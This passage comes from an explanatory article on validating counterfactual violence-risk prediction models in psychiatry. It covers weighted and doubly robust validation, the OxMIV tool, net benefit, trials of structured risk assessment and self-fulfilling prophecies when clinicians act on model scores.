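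Nobody can run that check for antipsychotics and violence, because the placebo trials that reported aggression had only 403 participants. For a single decision about starting an antipsychotic in schizophrenia, the shorter route is still probably the better one to try first, because it assumes a constant relative effect, whereas the longer one assumes that records capture patients' insight into their illness, their drug use and their doctors' private worries. The longer route is needed when no trial has compared the options, or when there is good reason to expect some patients to respond much less than others.

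### Why ordinary validation prefers the wrong model

Developers usually validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to new patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of severely ill patients would become violent if untreated. In a new group, treated in the same way as the patients used to build the model, 18.75% of the severely ill become violent. The model appears to exaggerate their risk by more than half, while an ordinary model that predicts 18.75% appears perfect.

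Testing the model only on patients who did not have the injection works here if the model includes severity, but it does not work in general. The calculator that uses only past violence correctly predicts a 21.7% risk for patients with past violence, but 13.9% of the untreated patients with past violence would become violent. A correct model would again appear to fail, because the untreated patients are, as a group, less severely ill than the patients for whom the model is meant.

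The better check keeps the untreated patients and weights them to represent everyone. Each of the 100 who are severely ill counts as four, as before, which recovers the 30%. The table compares the three approaches. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for violence and 0 for none, so lower is better.

| Measure | All 1,000 patients, as observed | The 640 without the injection, unweighted | The 640 without the injection, weighted |
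|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ÷ predicted violence, untreated-risk model | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC, either model | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Brier score, untreated-risk model | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.113 |
| Brier score, ordinary model | 0.089 | 0.075 | 0.118 |

Only the last column describes how the models would perform if nobody had the injection. The ordinary model ranks first in ordinary validation but second in weighted validation. The models have the same AUC because they put patients in the same order.

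Simulations by Boyer and colleagues show the same reversal. In ordinary validation, an unweighted model had a mean squared error of 2.9 and a weighted model had 5.5. When the researchers generated outcomes without treatment and tested the models against those, the error was 3.6 for the unweighted model and 1.0 for the weighted one. Developers also use validation error to choose between algorithms and settings, so the mistake can occur before the final test. Boyer and colleagues therefore recommend using the weighted error at that stage too.

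They then predicted ten-year heart disease risk without statins, using 4,149 Americans who were eligible for the drugs and had never taken them. In ordinary validation, the ordinary model had a slightly lower mean squared error than the weighted model (0.069 against 0.072). But the weighted model did slightly better under all three methods of estimating the error without statins, and the ordinary model generally underestimated the risk. The three methods should have agreed on the weighted model's AUC but gave 0.73, 0.75 and 0.78, so at least one of the models behind them was probably wrong.

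### Weighted calibration, AUC and Brier score

Let rᵢ be the predicted risk for patient i under option a. Let wᵢ be the weight, which is 1 / P(A = a | X) for patients who received option a and 0 for the rest. For a yes-or-no outcome and one treatment decision, the measures are:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ among patients with similar predictions, compared with their average prediction |
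| AUC | Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼYᵢ(1 − Yⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼYᵢ(1 − Yⱼ), where cᵢⱼ is 1 if rᵢ > rⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise |
| Brier score | (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − rᵢ)² |

The AUC compares every violent patient with every non-violent one, and each pair counts as the product of its two weights.

Keogh and van Geloven's *Prediction under interventions* (2023; journal version 2024) extended these measures to treatment that continues over time and to time-to-event outcomes. They censor patients who leave the strategy, as when building the model, and let each patient's weight accumulate over follow-up. A patient who becomes violent in month three gets the weight accumulated by then, and one who reaches 12 months without violence gets the weight for the full year.

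Their method needs exchangeability, positivity and consistency at every visit, and a correct model for the weights. The validation data must therefore include the predictors, the confounders, and the dates on which treatment started and stopped. The weights must also come from the validation data. In the region where doctors give the injection to only 25% of severely ill patients, each untreated severely ill patient should have a weight of 1.33. With the original weight of 4, the severely ill would make up two thirds of the weighted patients instead of 40%, and the estimated untreated risk for the whole group would be 21.7% instead of 15%.

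In simulations that deliberately broke the assumptions, the weighted measures were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than an unweighted test on patients who followed the strategy. Keogh and van Geloven then used data on 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver transplant. Their models predicted an average three-year risk of death, or of becoming too ill for the waiting list, of 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted outcomes. But the AUC was 0.78 for the risk without a transplant and only 0.55 for the risk with one, so the models could barely tell which patients would do badly after a transplant. A violence model needs separate results for each strategy because it could likewise perform well under one and poorly under another.

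The estimate of 30% for the severely ill is also imprecise. It comes from only 100 untreated people, so even with perfect weights its 95% interval runs from 21% to 39%, and a model predicting 22% would pass validation.

Weighting also fails without positivity, for instance if a fixed rule gives the injection to everybody with a score above 20%. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that hospitals often use such rules, and propose using data from randomised trials. A trial's control group gives an unbiased AUC, but using it alone discards the data from treated patients. Since the two groups are alike at the start, their method also uses the treated patients, counting one with an untreated risk of 30% as 0.3 of a violent untreated patient and 0.7 of a non-violent one. They average the result with a second estimate, which starts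 from the treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the estimated effect of treatment. In their experiments, the method chose the better of two models more reliably than the control group alone did.

### Screening calls about child welfare

The best-known application of counterfactual validation to a risk score comes from child protection. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and an investigation can prevent further trouble. The outcome was another call about the family within six months. They trained one model on all calls, so it predicted risk under past decisions. They trained the other only on calls that staff had not investigated, to predict the risk without an investigation.

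To compare them, Coston and colleagues used a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines weighting with a model of the outcome. Let s(X) be an estimate of the untreated risk and π(X) the chance of treatment. Each patient gets the score

s(X) + [(1 − A) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − s(X))

and the average score estimates the untreated risk. Among the 400 severely ill patients of the earlier example, s is 0.30 and π is 0.75. The 300 treated patients each score 0.3, the 30 violent untreated patients 3.1 and the 70 others −0.9, which averages 30%. If s were wrongly set at 0.20, the average would still be 30%. It would also be 30% if s were right and π were wrongly set at 0.50. With both errors it would be 25%. The developer gets two chances to be right, but both depend on having measured the confounders.

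Which model performed better depended on the evaluation method. The model trained on all calls did better when evaluated against observed outcomes, and the two performed equally well among uninvestigated calls. With the doubly robust estimate, the model of risk without investigation ranked calls better and was better calibrated, while the model trained on all calls underestimated the risk.

Since nobody knows the true risks, Coston and colleagues looked for outside evidence. They used the models to predict which investigated children the authorities would later remove from home. The model trained on all calls had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the other had an AUC of 0.62. If staff had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the first model would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, and the second would have missed 27%. This supports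 the doubly robust result, though 0.62 is modest. Social workers also decide which children to remove, so the check partly measures agreement with them.

The model of risk without investigation seemed to be calibrated differently for Black and white families when judged by observed outcomes. This was because staff had investigated Black families more often, which lowered their rate of further calls. The doubly robust estimate showed good calibration for both groups. A psychiatric service that supervises one ethnic group more closely could wrongly conclude in the same way that a correct model exaggerates that group's risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses doubly robust estimates to search for groups whose untreated risk a model gets wrong, including groups defined by features that the model doesn't use, such as socioeconomic status.

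### Validation when a confounder is missing

A badly wrong model can pass a weighted test. Suppose neither the training data nor the validation data include severity. The developer finds that 8.9% of untreated patients became violent and predicts 8.9% for everybody. In the new data, 8.9% of untreated patients again become violent, so the model appears perfectly calibrated, even though the true risk if no one were treated is 15%. Van Geloven and colleagues warned in 2020 that validating such predictions may require the same assumptions as making them. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease prediction in New Zealand, still describes validation as an outstanding challenge.

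Trial data offer partial protection against confounding. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (2025) shows how to fit a model either directly to patient records or by transferring trial results to the patients in those records. If both methods gave similar risk estimates, confounding would be a less likely explanation for them.

Developers without a trial can ask how much confounding would change their assessment of a model. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces the assumption that no confounder is missing with a limit on how far treated people's risk without treatment could differ from that of untreated people with the same features. The researcher can base this limit on a related outcome observed for everyone, or on the random assignment of cases to decision makers. The method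 then returns a range for each measure of performance.

For example, the severely ill patients who were treated might have had an untreated risk between 30%, the rate in those who weren't treated, and 45%. The untreated risk for the whole severely ill group would then be between 30% and 41%, so a prediction of 30% could be up to 11 points too low. For the ordinary model's 18.75% to be closer than 30% to the group's untreated risk, that risk would have to be below 24.4%, and the treated patients' untreated risk below 22.5%. Doctors would have to be choosing patients who were less dangerous than their records suggest, which is unlikely unless the most dangerous patients refuse the injection.

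Rambachan and colleagues applied this reasoning to personal loans at an Australian bank, which can observe defaults only among people who take out a loan. When they ignored unmeasured differences between borrowers and other applicants, a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large these differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear. Judging whether differences that large are plausible requires knowledge of the applicants or, in psychiatry, the patients.

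### Why no dataset can validate one person's effect

All of these methods test average risks among similar people. Among 100 men like the one whose risk is 14% off the injection and 4% on it, the injection might prevent violence by ten of the 14 who would otherwise be violent and make no difference to the other four. Or it might prevent violence by all 14 and provoke it in four men who would not otherwise have been violent. Even a perfect trial with a million such men would find risks of 14% and 4% in either case. It would show that the injection protects between 10% and 14% of them and harms up to 4%, but not which men. Comparing one man's years on and off the drug would not show how it affects him either, because his life changes between them.

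Algorithms do not remove this limit. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on simulated data to predict what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Different causal graphs can fit the same records and imply different outcomes for the same person, so the network gives a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. It assumes that the records contain every relevant variable and that random influences simply add to each effect. Psychiatric records rarely contain every relevant variable, and a yes-or-no outcome such as violence does not fit the additive assumption.

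## Deciding whether to use the model

A model can pass weighted validation and still do harm if a service uses it for the wrong decision. A team could respond to the same score by booking a longer interview, changing a prescription or keeping somebody in hospital. These uses need different estimates, and mistakes in each harm patients and the public in different ways.

### Triage, treatment and detention

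| Use | Estimate it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: choosing whom to assess further | Risk under current care | An extra interview, staff time and a "high risk" label in the file | A patient misses help that might have prevented an assault |
| Choosing a treatment | Risk under each option, and the difference | Side effects with no benefit | A patient goes without a treatment that would have worked |
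| Restricting liberty | Risk under each realistic arrangement, such as discharge with weekly visits or a longer stay | Months of detention for somebody who would have harmed nobody | An injured or dead victim, and a conviction for the patient |

Many false alarms are acceptable in triage if an interview is the only consequence, but a triage label that stays in the file could influence a decision about the patient's liberty years later. Duggan and Sarkar (2026), in *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, cite research in which jurors were twice as likely to deny parole to an offender labeled a "sexually violent predator" as to another offender with the same likelihood of future violence.

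A high risk under current care is a poor reason to detain someone, because it does not show that a longer stay would lower the risk or that close supervision at home would not. Mistaken releases are also more visible than unnecessary detentions. Starke and colleagues recall Angelo Izzo, whom the Italian authorities granted day release in 2004 for good behaviour, and who murdered a woman and her 14-year-old daughter nine months later. An unnecessary detention cannot be observed, because the detained patient has no chance to show that he would have been harmless in the community.

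Starke and colleagues also cite a review of 68 studies in which nine common tools had a median positive predictive value of 41%, so most people they flagged did not go on to offend. But excluding such tools from court would not remove the uncertainty. Duggan and Sarkar report that courts more readily admit unstructured clinical opinion than actuarial assessments, although actuarial assessments predict better.

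### OxMIV and its intended use

OxMIV is the best-developed factual tool for patients outside forensic care. It has 16 items:

- sex, age, education, personal income and receipt of benefits
- previous violent crime, drug misuse, alcohol misuse and self-harm
- parents' drug or alcohol misuse, parents' violent crime and siblings' violent crime
- recent treatment with antipsychotics, antidepressants or addiction drugs, and whether the patient is in hospital

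Fazel and colleagues derived the weights from 58,771 Swedes with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder, 830 of whom committed a violent offence within 12 months. Previous violent crime had the largest weight, with an odds ratio of 5.03. In 16,387 patients from other parts of Sweden, the AUC was 0.89. With a cut-off of 5%, only 11% of the patients above it offended, and 0.5% of those below it did.

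Whiting, Mallett and colleagues tested OxMIV on 1,145 people assessed by early intervention services in two English counties (*Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, 2023). They counted police reports of violent offences and any violence in the health records that involved a weapon or an injury. Within 12 months, 131 people (11%) had been violent. The AUC was 0.75 (interval 0.71–0.80), lower than in Sweden.

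The original model predicted about 24 violent patients when 131 were violent, largely because it had been trained on convictions, which are much rarer than violence. The researchers raised the model's constant until the average prediction matched the observed rate. This guaranteed a match only in the patients used for the correction, so a service elsewhere should check calibration again. *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* (Lamsma, Yu and colleagues, 2022) likewise recalibrated the tool for patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders.

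With a 10% cut-off, the corrected model had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 66%, compared with 40% and 89% for the clinicians' own notes. Whiting and colleagues conclude that OxMIV could find many patients whom clinicians miss, but it flagged about 440 people and the clinicians flagged 167. If the scores of violent and non-violent patients follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 implies that OxMIV would have a sensitivity of about 39% at the clinicians' specificity. Most of its advantage in sensitivity may therefore come from flagging more people.

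The comparison also favours the tool because clinicians could act on their judgements, and any violence they prevented would make their warnings look like false alarms. The researchers calculated the OxMIV scores afterwards, so nobody acted on them.

Fazel and colleagues intend the tool to support clinical judgement in identifying patients at low risk and choosing whom to assess further. They say services cannot use a high score to detain people or extend their detention without other clinical factors and a detailed assessment. They also rule out using it for forensic patients, for released prisoners or to assess inpatients' risk of violence before discharge. The original calculator reports every risk of 20% or more as "≥20%", so it cannot distinguish a risk of 25% from one of 80%. Whiting and colleagues add that any intervention linked to the score must be harmless.

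These limits fit the evidence. OxMIV is a reasonable aid to triage in early psychosis services, once a service has checked its calibration.

### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity do not show whether finding more violent patients is worth the extra false alarms. Net benefit combines the two by giving each false alarm a weight:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

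Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which a service thinks an intervention is worth offering. If t is 10%, the weight is 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9, so missing one violent patient is as bad as intervening unnecessarily with nine others.

The counts below come from the English study, with some rounding.

| Who gets the intervention | Violent patients reached | Others reached | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
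|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 131 | 1,014 | 16 |
| Those the clinicians identified | 52 | 115 | 34 |
| Those with an OxMIV risk of at least 10% | 93 | 345 | 48 |

For OxMIV, the calculation is (93 − 345 / 9) / 1,145 = 0.048. Compared with the clinicians' judgement, using OxMIV is worth as much as identifying 14 more violent patients per 1,000 with no additional false alarms.

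The result depends on the weight. If one unnecessary intervention were as bad as one missed violent patient, as some might argue about detention, t would be 50% and the weight would be 1. Intervening with everyone above the 10% cut-off would then have a net benefit of (93 − 345) / 1,145, or minus 220 per 1,000. For the clinicians' list it would be minus 55. Detaining nobody would be better than using either.

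Net benefit also counts every violent patient reached equally, whether or not the intervention works for that patient. In the earlier example of a programme with 100 places, the programme lowered the first group's 35% risk by one percentage point and halved the second group's 30% risk. With t at 10%, net benefit is 35 − 65/9 = 27.8 if the places go to the first group and 30 − 70/9 = 22.2 if they go to the second. The first group scores higher, although treating it prevents violence by one patient instead of 15. A service choosing a treatment should therefore count the violence prevented, which requires a causal estimate.

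### Trials of risk assessment

The most direct way to test a tool is to give it to some clinicians and not others, then compare how many of their patients become violent. Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues (2013), in *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry*, did this in three Dutch clinics by randomising 58 case managers, who had 632 clients in the trial. In the intervention group, manager and client each completed a version of START, a structured list of strengths and vulnerabilities, and used both versions to agree on a treatment plan.

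The share of clients with a violent or criminal incident in the previous six months fell from 22% to 15% across both trial groups. The odds of an incident at follow-up were 1.46 times as high in the intervention group as under usual care, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.44. The trial found no reduction from the START assessments, and the interval makes a fall of more than 11% in the odds unlikely. Without a control group, the clinics might have credited START with the overall fall in incidents.

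The trial had weaknesses. Only 65% of the intervention group had the new kind of plan review even once, and the trial left out 44% of eligible clients because their managers did not complete the first rating in time. Managers also recorded the incidents and knew which group they were in. But the clients' own reports and an analysis of only those who had received the intervention gave similar results.

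A risk assessment can prevent violence only through the care that follows it, so even a useful tool would have a small effect. If OxMIV raised the share of future violent patients who get help from 40% to 71%, and that help prevented violence by 30% of those who received it, the rate of violence would fall from 11.4% to about 10.4%. A trial would need roughly 13,500 people in each arm to detect that fall, and more after accounting for patients who share a clinician.

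Some results are better on acute wards, where staff can act within hours. *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008) describes a trial of 14 wards in which risk assessment was compulsory after admission and staff had to review prevention for every high-risk patient. It reports that the incidence of aggression fell substantially. *Aggression and seclusion on acute psychiatric wards* (2011) describes a trial of daily risk assessment on four wards with 597 patients. Aggression fell on the two wards that used the assessment scales, but the number of seclusions did not. With only two wards in each group, a difference in staffing or leadership could have produced much of the result.

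*Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (2020) reports that the average time in seclusion rose by more than ten hours after structured assessment began, although the ward had hoped it would fall. Nurses felt more stressed and spent less time with patients.

The most striking recent result comes from Denmark. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* (2022) reports a trial that introduced START to eight forensic units in stages, in random order. The rate of mechanical restraint was 82% lower in periods when patients had a current START assessment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, for several reasons:

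- The outcome was restraint, which staff decide on, and not violence.
- The analysis compared periods with and without an assessment instead of following the random order. Units that lost key staff stopped assessing, so staff shortages may have coincided with the comparison periods.
- The study included only the 50 men who had a severe aggressive episode in their first month. Many of those months probably came before the first assessment, and people selected at their worst tend to improve anyway.

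Together, the trials give some support for using short checklists on acute wards when staff must act on a high score. They do not show that longer assessments reduce violence after discharge.

### When acting on a score changes the data

Once staff act on a model's predictions, its accuracy no longer shows whether using it does good. Suppose a hospital has always discharged patients when their treatment ends. A model correctly predicts that, of 1,000 such patients, 200 have a 20% risk of violence over the next year and the other 800 have a 5% risk. The hospital then starts refusing discharge to patients in the higher-risk group, and counts violence on the ward as well as outside. The amount of violence it counts depends on how the refusal affects those patients.

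| Effect of refusing discharge | Violent, of 200 with high scores | Violent, of all 1,000 | AUC | Observed ÷ predicted, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 | 80 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Raises their risk to 30% | 60 | 100 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| Changes nothing | 40 | 80 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Lowers their risk to 5% | 10 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, patients lose their housing and their hope of leaving, and assault people on a crowded ward. The rule makes 20 more patients violent, yet the AUC rises. In the last row, refusal prevents violence by 30 patients, but the model ranks people no better than chance. A manager who monitored only the AUC would therefore keep the rule that increased violence and drop the one that reduced it.

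van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, define these situations formally. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it, and harmful if acting on it makes the outcome worse for some group. They prove that a model can be both. If a hospital used to discharge everyone and now detains those with high scores, a higher AUC means that the rule did harm and a lower one that it helped. If it used to detain everyone and now releases those with low scores, the meanings are reversed. In their simulations, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

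If the model's 20% prediction is correct both before and after the rule is introduced, the patients' risk must be the same whether the hospital discharges or detains them. In that case, 200 people have lost their liberty without any reduction in violence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated after deployment is useless for choosing treatment.

The theory assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone alike, that the patient mix stays the same and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals already discharge some patients and keep others, so a change in AUC alone can't show whether the model helped or harmed patients. The theory also defines harm only by the predicted outcome, violence, and leaves out the harm of unnecessary detention. In the last row of the table, the rule therefore counts as beneficial even though 160 of the 200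 detained patients would not have been violent if released.

Poor calibration can also mislead. A team that sees a 30% rate in the second row may think that the model underestimated the danger, retrain it, and find even stronger grounds for refusing discharge. But the rate could also rise because staff record incidents on the ward more closely.

The rule also violates positivity, so the hospital's records can no longer show how patients with high scores would manage in the community. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem, in which a model excludes some patients from a form of life support, so later improvements in the technology go unnoticed because those patients never receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent learning even when it does not change the outcome. A man who assaults a nurse after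 the hospital refuses to discharge him might also have assaulted someone at home, but the hospital cannot learn whether he would have.

van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, which cannot detect this kind of harm. Services should also track outcomes and treatment decisions, but comparing periods before and after a model's introduction can confuse its effect with other changes. The researchers therefore recommend trials that randomise which clinicians see the model's output. For a discharge model, such a trial should count days in detention as well as violence.

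### Judging a published causal model

A reader can use nine steps to check a paper that presents a "causal" model of violence. The table applies them to the 2015 model by Coid and colleagues, who called their same-period analysis causal.

| Check | What to ask | The 2015 model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated estimand | Does the paper name the treatment, the comparison, the patients, the outcome and the period? | No. It estimates odds ratios for ratings such as violent ideation and names no treatment that would change them |
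| Time zero | Do eligibility, treatment and follow-up start together? | No. Ratings and violence cover the same six months |
| Graph | Does the paper draw its causal assumptions and defend the missing arrows? | No. It selects "explanatory" variables by statistical significance, a test that mediators pass as easily as confounders |
| Confounders | Did researchers measure the common causes well, before treatment began? | Only in part. Age, gender, ethnicity and diagnosis come from the start, but other adjustments use ratings from the same six months as the violence |
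| Overlap | Did some patients of every kind receive each option? | Nobody can check, because the model has no treatment options |
| Outcome source | Who recorded the violence, and did they know about the exposure? | Staff interviews, clinical files and police records. The interviews and files also supplied the ratings |
| Sensitivity analysis | How strong would a hidden bias have to be to explain the result? | The odds ratio of 6.98 for violent ideation gives an E-value of at least 4.7, but E-values cover only confounding |
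| Counterfactual validation | Did researchers test predictions under each option? | No. Its AUCs show only how well the ratings separate violent from non-violent patients |
| Impact trial | Did using the model reduce violence? | No trial has tested it |

The order of the checks matters because passing a later one cannot make up for failing either of the first two. Even an E-value as high as 4.7 cannot rule out hindsight bias among the study's raters. Their close agreement (0.92 for the HCR-20, on 20 cases) cannot rule it out either, since they could all share the same bias.

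A model that passes the first seven checks is a credible research finding. Passing the eighth as well justifies a trial, and a service should wait for the trial's result before letting the model determine treatment or detention. The 2015 model falls well short of that standard, but its largest odds ratio was for poor coping, so researchers could randomise discharged patients to coping-skills therapy or usual care. The people who record violence should not know which patients received the therapy.
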